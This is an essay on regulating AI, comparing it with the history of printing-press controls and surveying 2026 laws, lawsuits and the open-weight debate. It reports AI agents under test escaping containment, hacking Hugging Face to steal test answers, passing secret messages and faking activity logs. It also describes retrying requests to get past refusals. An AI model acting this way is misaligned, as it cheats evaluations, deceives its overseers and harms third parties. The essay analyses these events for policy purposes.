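They then separate two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids a particular publication outright, and courts almost never allow it. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. But in 1979 the government persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

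Mark and Scher put secrecy rules for AI research in this category. If officials classified a paper on training methods and tried to stop its publication, they would need hard evidence of an imminent danger, and a theory about what future models might do would probably not be enough.

A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model is an administrative prior restraint, which courts accept more readily than other prior restraints. If the law regulates speech based on its content, it needs clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a duty on the government to justify a refusal. The government would also have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. If the law is neutral about content, the test is easier to meet and these safeguards may be unnecessary.

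It is hard to say which test would apply. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests concern dangerous conduct, such as helping someone build a weapon, rather than opinions. But testers judge a language model by reading what it writes, and a rule against giving instructions for a biological weapon is a rule about content. Mark and Scher accept that a court might see it that way, but they still expect licensing to survive, because in 2010 the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban even training in peaceful dispute resolution for terrorist groups. They favour restrictions on dangerous AI, so their forecast may be a little hopeful, but they set out the opposing arguments fairly.

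The June directive would have fallen short on at least two of the four safeguards. Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, so Anthropic had no clear standard to meet. The company also had to seek a licence before the government had justified withholding one. The department might have replied that it was controlling an export, not speech.

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle 2026) recommends building the safeguards into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights count as speech. This seems sensible, since developers would benefit from clear standards and quick decisions even if the Constitution did not require them. Quick decisions may be the hardest to provide. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure could be too slow for a field where new models appear every few months.

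### The open-weight dispute of July 2026

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on servers it controlled. A developer cannot do this once it has published a model's weights. In July 2026, as the White House accused China of stealing from Anthropic, James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese AI models.

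The letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI signed soon afterwards, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reports 32 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the Linux Foundation.

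The signatories argued that open weights let a business keep its own data, adapt a model to its needs and avoid depending on one supplier. They also expected more competition and lower prices. On security, they argued that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams would find flaws that a single company might miss. If everyone relied on a few closed models, one failure could affect them all. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, also reports a warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems.

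They also defended distillation as a routine technique and wanted the government to deal with unlawful copying through specific legal and commercial rules rather than a general restriction.

The case for restriction starts from a risk that the letter's signatories concede: once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses control of them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Mark and Scher would also require approval before release because, they argue, a capable open model could give terrorists help that terrorists would otherwise lack the resources to obtain. Anthropic, which did not sign the letter, supports compulsory testing and a government power to block high-risk models.

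Both sides had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who runs a model, while a company that sells access to a closed model loses customers when a free one is nearly as good. The signatories are probably right that open models help defenders. But the benefit depends on how quickly defenders can use them, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw that nobody has repaired. The balance between helping defenders and helping attackers could therefore differ between a modest model and one with Mythos's abilities, and a rule covering all open weights would be too broad.

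Even a well-designed restriction might not affect the models that worried US officials. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at certain points in the chain. An American export licence can delay an American developer's release, but it cannot control a file that a Chinese company has already put online.

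The White House left open-weight models out of its August framework. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption the day after the meeting, and the Chinese report describes it as applying for the time being. The exemption spared smaller developers a review, and it did little harm as long as the models best at hacking were closed. If an open model became as good at hacking, the government would have no agreed way to review it, even though open models are the only kind that nobody can withdraw after release.

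## Controls on AI developers, deployers and users, 2023 to 2026

Officials cannot recall an open-weight model after its release, but they can still regulate its developer, deployers and users. Developer-level control applies to a company that builds AI models, whichever model it is building. Deployer-level control applies to a business or public body that uses a model in a product or a decision. User-level control applies to the person who gives the model instructions.

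### One fraud under three kinds of rule

Suppose a criminal uses an AI app to copy the voice of a company's finance director, then calls a junior employee and persuades her to send $200,000 to a foreign account.

| Rule on | Whom it reaches | When | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the voice model | Before release, and while the model is on sale | Require tests for misuse, or a hidden mark in the audio |
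| Deployer | The start-up that sells the app; the bank | When a customer makes a recording or a payment | Require proof of the speaker's consent; hold unusual payments |
| User | The criminal | Usually after the money has gone | Close his account; prosecute him for fraud |

A rule on the developer takes effect earliest, but the developer knows least about any particular customer. The same copied voice could read out a birthday message or a demand for money. The start-up that copies the voice can ask whether the finance director agreed to the copying, and the bank can see that the company has never paid this account before. Criminal law burdens only the guilty, but the police have to find the criminal first, and he may live in another country.

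Lawyers often favour putting the duty on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) discusses this principle for AI. In this case that party is probably the bank, since ringing the real finance director takes two minutes. If the criminal had instead asked a model for help with a biological weapon, a bank would have had little chance of noticing, and the developer would probably have been the least-cost avoider.

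### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 paper concerns AI's largest dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. As an illustration, they suggest a law covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They put the number of American firms working at the frontier at five to ten.

Their main objection to rules on models is that nobody has found a good way to define a dangerous model. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics, partly because it did more computing before answering. California's SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it.

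Training compute is also harder to count than the simple formula suggests. A developer might or might not count the computing that produced artificial training data, or a training run that crashed and had to restart. Two states could therefore set the same threshold and disagree about which models crossed it. A law could instead cover models shown to have dangerous abilities, but then companies would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

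Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Hundreds of small models working together might do more harm than one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a failure of management can suddenly make a safe product risky. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense for governments to approve medicines one by one.

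Ball and Ramakrishnan have two objections to rules on uses. The first is that some problems, such as a tendency to deceive people, may develop during training, and the businesses that later use the model can seldom detect or correct them. The second is that rules on uses burden far more people. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected decisions about jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

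A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting itself into several firms. But courts can already treat linked firms as one, and so few companies develop frontier AI that a split would be easy to spot.

The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to this. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has since said that open models are only months behind the best closed ones, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. If imitating an ability costs a tenth as much as inventing it, a rival could match a $1 billion project for $100 million and never come under the law. Regulating developers is therefore best suited to dangers that appear first at the leading companies, and it may give governments only a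 short time to prepare before those dangers spread.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act both set a test for models and impose duties on companies. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a large frontier developer if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such a mixture as a sensible intermediate step.

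The table draws on the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| All frontier developers | Publish a report on each new model before release | The same |
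| Large developers only | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | The same, and register with the state; private companies name anyone owning 5 per cent or more |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
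| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A safety framework is a company's own account of how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do about them. The laws mostly require companies to publish their frameworks and follow them. Neither state sets a standard that a framework has to meet.

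Both laws define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so they would not cover the voice fraud. Five thousand such frauds would cause $1 billion in damage, but they would probably count as separate incidents.

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. One violation of SB 53 could cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue at most 0.2 per cent of that revenue, and it would cost the largest developers a much smaller share. The EU's maximum is 3 per cent.

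In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this light approach as a way to gather evidence. If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait too long, people may be harmed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and gives the state some means of checking them. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from another Washington think tank, also calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

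Illinois has gone further with a law that requires outside evaluations of frontier developers. California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York also dropped one from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, according to CSIS.

### Compliance with SB 53 so far

The advocacy group ARI predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

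Early experience has mostly supported this. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex. OpenAI's framework promised extra safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse in hacking. According to Fortune (2026), the group said the release lacked the safeguards meant to stop the model from deceiving people or sabotaging research. OpenAI disputed the accusation.

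A much more serious event followed that summer, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, some of the agents exploited a software flaw to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. They left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

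SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. An official from the state's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured. The agents had deceived people, but they did so during a test, and the law's rule on deceptive models covers only deception outside an evaluation. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

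OpenAI itself disclosed the attack and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. It limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. That is plausible, since the bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. But an audit might have missed the flaw, and nobody can tell what companies would have done differently under a law that never took effect.

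The attack changed OpenAI's position on regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential data.

California has since prepared stricter rules, but most are not yet law. In September Newsom signed one act creating a system of state-approved AI auditors and another requiring auditors to register from 2029. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that neither act requires developers to hire an auditor. A developer that volunteers for an audit may be able to use it in its defence if it is later sued.

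On 18 November California published recommendations for compulsory outside testing, state safety standards, and powers to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to limit AI that designs its own successors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). A shutdown order would control the model itself, so California is moving back towards the kind of rule Newsom vetoed in 2024. In early December Newsom was planning an order to help agencies prepare for new AI laws before the legislature passed them (Wolffe, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, 2026).

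The federal government has opposed state AI laws and prefers self-regulation. Duball reported in October that companies were beginning to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The executive branch was also considering an industry body whose rules would bind every frontier developer. An article in Lawfare proposes letting developers appeal the body's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body would probably understand the technology better than most officials, but it could protect its largest members.

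### High-risk uses in Europe and Colorado

The EU's AI Act divides the duties for high-risk uses between the company that makes a system and the organisation that deploys it. High-risk uses include ranking job applicants, scoring people for credit, marking exams and deciding who gets public benefits. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU relies on the manufacturer's own declaration that its product meets the rules.

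An employer that uses AI to rank applicants must follow the maker's instructions and have a competent person oversee the system. The employer must also watch for problems, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell its workers and the applicants that it is using the system. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using the system.

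Some duties have to fall on the deployer, because ranking applicants fairly can depend on an employer's own data and decisions, which the developer never sees. The same rules would do little about the voice fraud. The act also requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, but criminals are unlikely to comply.

The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them because the necessary technical standards were not ready. Under the proposal, the duties for uses such as hiring and credit would start no later than December 2027. Even on the original schedule, the duties would have applied for only four months by early December 2026, which is too short a time to show whether they prevent unfair decisions.

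Colorado passed a similar law in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, including decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers would have to assess their systems every year, tell people when AI played a substantial part in a decision, and let them appeal against unfavourable decisions. Before any company had to comply, the legislature delayed the law's start from February to June 2026 and then considered proposals for a narrower law. Colorado therefore offers little evidence for or against Ball and Ramakrishnan's warning about the cost of rules on uses.

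### Should the rules attach to use?

IEEE Spectrum's *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* (2026) argues against regulating models because their files are easy to copy. Once copies circulate, a rule on the model binds mainly the companies willing to obey it. The article proposes controls where AI reaches the public (app stores, cloud providers and payment systems) and where it could harm someone.

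The venture capital firm a16z makes a similar argument from criminal law. If someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how companies make hammers. In the firm's view, rules based on the mathematics of a model would make it harder for small companies to compete and would not change who is liable for fraud. The firm invests in AI start-ups, so it has an interest in light rules for them, but its point about fraud is sound because the offence is the same whether or not the criminal used AI.

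These controls would help with the voice fraud. An app store could remove services that copy voices without consent, and a cloud provider could stop hosting them. A criminal could avoid both by running an open-weight model on his own computer, but he would still need a bank to move the money.

Rules on use would have done much less about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so no app store or business customer was in a position to stop them. Supporters of rules on use could answer that OpenAI was itself the user and that hacking was already illegal. But a rule on the developer could have required better containment before the test began.

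Deployers also cannot remove a dangerous ability from a model they buy. A hospital can have a doctor decide whether to follow an AI system's advice, but still has no way to search the model for a hidden tendency to deceive.

Punishment after the event works badly when the harm is very large. If a user with $50,000 in savings causes $1 billion of damage, a court can recover only 0.005 per cent of the loss, and a long prison sentence does not repair the rest. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the state's AI safety bill, compared the problem to national security, where "you don't wait for an attack and then decide what to do". Rules on use probably work better for frequent, smaller harms, but a rare catastrophe needs a control that applies before the harm occurs.

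### Account bans, identity checks and criminal law

A company that runs a model on its own servers can close the account of anyone who misuses it without going to court. But the ban may cost the offender very little. Suppose a fraudster earns an average of $40 a call and makes 50 calls before the company notices. If a new account costs $20, replacing the banned one costs the fraudster 1 per cent of the $2,000 already earned.

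Identity checks could make it much harder for a fraudster to open another account, because they would need a stolen or borrowed identity. Every honest customer would also have to hand over personal documents. At the time of the June 2026 export controls, Anthropic could not reliably check even its users' nationality.

AI companies publish reports about accounts they have closed for fraud or hacking. These reports give examples of misuse but not the share of offenders the companies catch, because undetected accounts do not appear in them. The reports also leave out people who run open-weight models privately.

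Criminal law covers those people too, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that identity fraud and the distribution of child abuse images are already crimes. Its weakness is detection, because AI lets one person run many more frauds at once without giving the police more investigators. If the number of frauds rises tenfold and the police solve the same number as before, each fraud is a tenth as likely to lead to an arrest. A longer sentence for using AI would do little to offset that, because a criminal who does not expect to be caught has little reason to fear the penalty.

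### State attorneys general against OpenAI

States have also tried to make developers pay for harm after it happens. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

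California sued OpenAI over the company's own conduct. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena at the end of September. In November he accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety and calls the company a "public nuisance", as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports.

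Public nuisance law long predates AI and covers conduct that endangers the public. It lets a state act against harms that lawmakers did not foresee, including an attack that fell outside SB 53's reporting rule. A court can also compel a company to answer questions about its safeguards, which METR and Redwood had agreed not to examine.

Lawsuits are slow, though, and a company cannot know in advance what a judge will consider adequate. These cases are too recent to show whether the threat of damages makes developers more careful. OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 before California sued, so the attack, the public reaction or the prospect of stricter rules elsewhere may have influenced the company more than the threat of damages did.

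### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department imposed a sanction on a whole company in its dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. Anthropic argued in court that the designation was retaliation for its attempt to control how one of its users used Claude.

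The government made the designation under two laws, and courts have disagreed about it. A federal court in northern California granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's security argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

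The security argument has some basis, since an army would not want a supplier to change a system during an operation. But almost every developer can alter the models it runs, so the same reasoning could apply to Anthropic's competitors. The government could also address the risk through a contract that fixed the model version and required notice of changes. Designating the whole company goes much further, because it can also affect models and contracts unrelated to weapons or surveillance.

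## How far the comparison between printing and AI holds

A joiner who built a printing press in 1580 had no say in what its owner printed, but Anthropic can change Claude after the Pentagon has started using it. Differences like this limit what we can learn about AI from the history of printing, but people still compare the two. Sam Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that the world faced a "printing press moment", according to Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*. Writers have also used the history of the press to argue about AI regulation, mostly against controls on models.

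### Three histories with one conclusion

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, opposes licences for AI models. He regards a model as a general-purpose tool like a pen or a computer, which nobody can guarantee to be harmless. He argues that the only way to prevent misuse would be to keep the full model inside a few companies and give everyone else a restricted service. In his view, this would give those companies an enormous advantage, and outsiders would try to get the model by theft or bribery. Howard would rather make people liable for the harm they do with AI and require disclosure when someone connects it to sensitive infrastructure.

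Howard quotes the policy analysts Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro on the history of printing. They write that policymakers were "unlikely to do much to regulate and restrict" the printing press. This is wrong, since Francis I threatened printers with hanging and Star Chamber had unreported presses destroyed. A more accurate history would have helped Howard's case, because the English and French limits on printers kept the trade in a few hands, and he expects licences to do the same in AI.

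Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, thinks governments cannot dictate the behaviour of thousands of models. In Brookings' *Gutenberg’s message to the AI era* (2024), he recommends overseeing AI's effects instead, through audits, transparency and new expert agencies. He says that Pope Leo X, unable to control a widely dispersed technology in 1515, "focused on its output". But Leo's decree required approval of a text before anyone printed it, and so before it could have any effect. The closest AI equivalent would be official approval of a model or its answers in advance, which Wheeler does not want. Other rulers did control the technology, at least in part. English law confined nearly all legal printing to London for over a century, and France limited Paris to 36 printing shops.

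In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes a pattern in which people admire a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. The press is his first case, and he finds the same pattern with novels, comic books and ChatGPT. He thinks the general law on fraud, injury and contract can already deal with most of AI's problems, and that special statutes tend to protect large companies. He cites Bluesky, a small competitor that left Mississippi after a state law made social media platforms check users' ages.

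Dickinson says the Church turned against the press as the Reformation gained momentum, but controls began earlier. The University of Cologne was approving books by 1475, and the Lateran decree came two years before Luther's theses. Some of the bishops who wanted controls were still ordering books from printers, so admiration and regulation overlapped from the start. The end of English licensing in 1695 supports his legal argument better. The government then relied on the general law of libel and treason, which could still be brutal, and the trade grew.

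These writers disagree about what governments did to the press. In Howard's quotation, governments left it alone; in Wheeler's account, they could not control it; and in Dickinson's, they stifled it with rules. All three still prefer to regulate what people do with AI, so the history probably has little to do with their preference.

### Who shapes the rules

The most careful of these comparisons, Ali Ekber Cinar's *Understanding technology regulation through history* (2025), covers English press law from the 1470s to 1710. Cinar finds that rulers supported printing until it threatened them, and that rules usually came from bargains between interest groups. Once those groups had formed an alliance, only an outside shock could break it. Economic power largely decided which groups prevailed. Cinar concludes that a wide range of groups should take part in regulation, to guard against monopoly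 and censorship. Cinar acknowledges that the study relies mainly on secondary sources, does not examine how well officials enforced the laws, and makes no prescriptions for AI.

Much of the record fits the comparison. The Crown and the Stationers' Company made a bargain in 1557 that lasted until the crisis of 1641. John Locke fits less well, because he supplied several of the reasons for ending licensing despite having no business in the book trade. He had friends in Parliament, who may have given him more influence than money would have.

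Following the advice to involve many groups can produce deadlock. After 1695 the Stationers, the Church and the Crown all wanted new press laws, but they wanted different ones, and nine bills failed. That deadlock prevented censorship, but people who want a working AI safety law might not welcome the same result.

The Stationers' record also suggests what may happen if AI developers help write or enforce rules. The wardens knew the London shops better than any official did, and developers similarly know AI better than officials do. But the Company probably pursued piracy of its members' books harder than sedition. An AI industry body might likewise act faster against competitors who distil its members' models than against harm to people outside the industry. This is a prediction, because no such body can yet enforce rules.

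In the Reason article, the economist Bruce Yandle uses his theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain why such arrangements last. He argues that a regulation is most durable when one group wants it on moral grounds and another profits from it. Both groups wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales, Baptists because they thought the sales were wrong and bootleggers because the ban closed their legal competitors. Yandle suspects that Altman's 2023 call for licences combined both motives.

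He compares it with Elizabeth I giving printing rights to a guild member to censor books. The history is imprecise, because Elizabeth gave patents to several printers, largely for profitable books such as almanacs, and the guild already had its monopoly from Mary. But the theory describes 1586 very well, when the guild warned of heresy and treason and got protection for its members' schoolbooks.

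Dickinson describes a more recent case, that of American comic books. In 1954, after Senate hearings on comics and juvenile delinquency, publishers adopted their own code because they feared federal regulation. It banned explicit violence and required respect for established authority, and it shaped comics for decades. Congress would almost certainly have faced a First Amendment challenge if it had passed the rule about authority. An industry that polices itself under threat of regulation can therefore end up with stricter rules than a legislature could impose.

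### How many producers, and what it costs to join them

London had 23 printing houses in 1583 and perhaps 60 in 1663. Fewer developers lead the AI industry. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) lists the five with the most computing capacity as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. A list that Epoch AI compiled in mid-2025 has 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from about a dozen developers.

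Watching the leading five would still miss a great deal. By Epoch AI's estimate, they together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Far more people adapt open-weight models, and the Stationers never had to supervise a trade in which so many customers could rebuild the press. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main site for sharing these models, reports that industry's share of model development fell from around 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025. Models from individuals and from groups without a clear home country account for about half of all downloads.

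A press cost about a third of a pressman's yearly wage. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive AI training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4's in 2023. A $500 million run would equal 5,000 years' pay for someone earning $100,000 a year. The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only a tenth of it on the final runs for released models. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic now spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, including the cost of serving customers.

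Companies that follow the leaders can spend much less because they avoid many of the failed experiments. The table uses Epoch AI's index of general ability and estimates of training compute.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (operations) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
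| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about an eleventh of its compute, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. These comparisons also leave out whatever the two Chinese developers learned from others' methods and models. Both open models fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, which the much weaker GPT-4 exceeded.

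### Copying, hiding and crossing borders

A printer had to set the type again for a seized pamphlet, but deleting one copy of a model leaves the others in place, and there may be a great many. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, says people downloaded them more than 3 billion times in six months, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* gives lower figures from Hugging Face, which counted 2.045 billion downloads for the year to August and 151,448 models derived from Qwen. Alibaba claims over 300,000 derived models. Google's models had 418 million downloads and Meta's had 227 million.

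Download counts overstate the number of users, since one company's computers may download the same file many times. But even if only one Qwen download in a thousand produced a lasting copy, there would still be about two million copies to find.

Models can also be copied quickly, since a one-terabyte file takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit a second. But running a model of that size requires a server with several expensive chips, whereas anyone who could read could use a copied pamphlet. Controls on hardware could therefore still limit the use of the largest models, though small ones run on an ordinary computer.

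Training a leading model is much harder to hide than a printing press was. A site with 100,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, needs 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, whose records could serve the same purpose as the lists of buyers that British type founders once kept. The leading developers still rely on data centres, although Howard expected in 2023 that volunteers would avoid such scrutiny by pooling their home computers over the internet.

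An inspector who finds a data centre can't tell from outside what is happening in it. Developers rarely disclose exactly which chips they have, so Epoch AI has to estimate this from their spending and electricity use. The developer can see far more because it can record every request that customers make to a hosted model, whereas no licenser ever knew what a reader did with a book. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately doesn't have to move equipment by wagon, as the Marprelate printers did, and is at least as hard to find.

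Chinese open-weight models now play much the same part as Dutch and Swiss presses once did. According to Hugging Face's spring report, they made up 41 per cent of downloads in the previous year. They also follow the leading models closely. Epoch AI found in the spring that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones in general ability by an average of four months since January 2026.

The gap in hacking ability is a little wider. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI estimated six to seven months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American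 models. A restriction that applied only to American models might therefore delay the spread of an ability by around half a year, which could be worthwhile if defenders used the time to repair their systems.

The French order of 1783 worked because bales of books had to pass through customs. A government seeking the same effect today would have to block the sites that host AI model files, as China did with Hugging Face in 2023. Even then, it could not stop people from sharing copies privately.

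The comparison with Dutch printers also fails on content. Dutch printers sold French readers what French censors had forbidden, and readers could use the books as sold. Chinese models carry restrictions from their own government, such as refusals to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, though users with the weights can train some of these restrictions away.

### Press or book?

Whether a model is more like a press or a book depends largely on how its developer releases it.

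| | Hand press | Printed book | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces new texts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Users can copy it cheaply | No | Only by resetting it or writing it out | No, unless the weights leak | Yes |
| Special equipment needed to use it | The press itself | None | The developer supplies it | Yes, for the largest models |
| The supplier can change it after sale | No | No | Yes | No |
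| The supplier can see how people use it | No | No | Yes | No |

A hosted model is probably most like a printing shop. The customer brings a job, the owner keeps the machine, and someone in the shop could read the text before it goes out. Many rules for printers, including licences, customer records and liability for what they print, therefore have workable equivalents for developers of hosted models.

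An open-weight model is like a press that people can copy as easily as a file. Before release, officials can deal with one developer, much as a licenser could deal with one manuscript. After release, they have to find the people who use the model or control the hardware it needs. The same model could therefore need one kind of rule while its developer hosts it and another once the weights are public.

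This also complicates approval. Daniel Carpenter (2024) studied whether drug-style approval could work for the most advanced models, and one problem he lists is the difficulty of defining the regulated product. In 1637, English law simply required a new licence for every reprint of a book. If officials treated each of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives as a new product, one examiner testing a model every working day would need about 600 years to test them all. Officials would have to exempt most altered models, even though a small alteration can remove a safeguard.

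Mark and Scher expect American courts to protect training algorithms but not weights. If the courts do so, they will in effect treat the algorithm as a book and the weights as a press.

Restricting open models can also hurt defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, considers this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Both could be right, since most hospitals lack the engineers Hugging Face has to put a new model to work in an emergency.

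### A machine that can refuse

A rule on an AI model can distinguish between uses, which a limit on presses could not. A compositor could refuse to set a seditious pamphlet, but the press printed whatever type he locked into it. Developers can train a model to decline some requests and answer others, much as copier makers design their machines to block copies of banknotes.

Refusals are least reliable in open-weight models. AISI warns that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse a model's refusal training. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of its hacking tasks, the testers asked again. If a model refuses a request four times out of five, and each attempt is independent, someone who asks five times has a 67 per cent chance of getting an answer. The developer of a hosted model can notice the repeated requests, add a filter or close the account.

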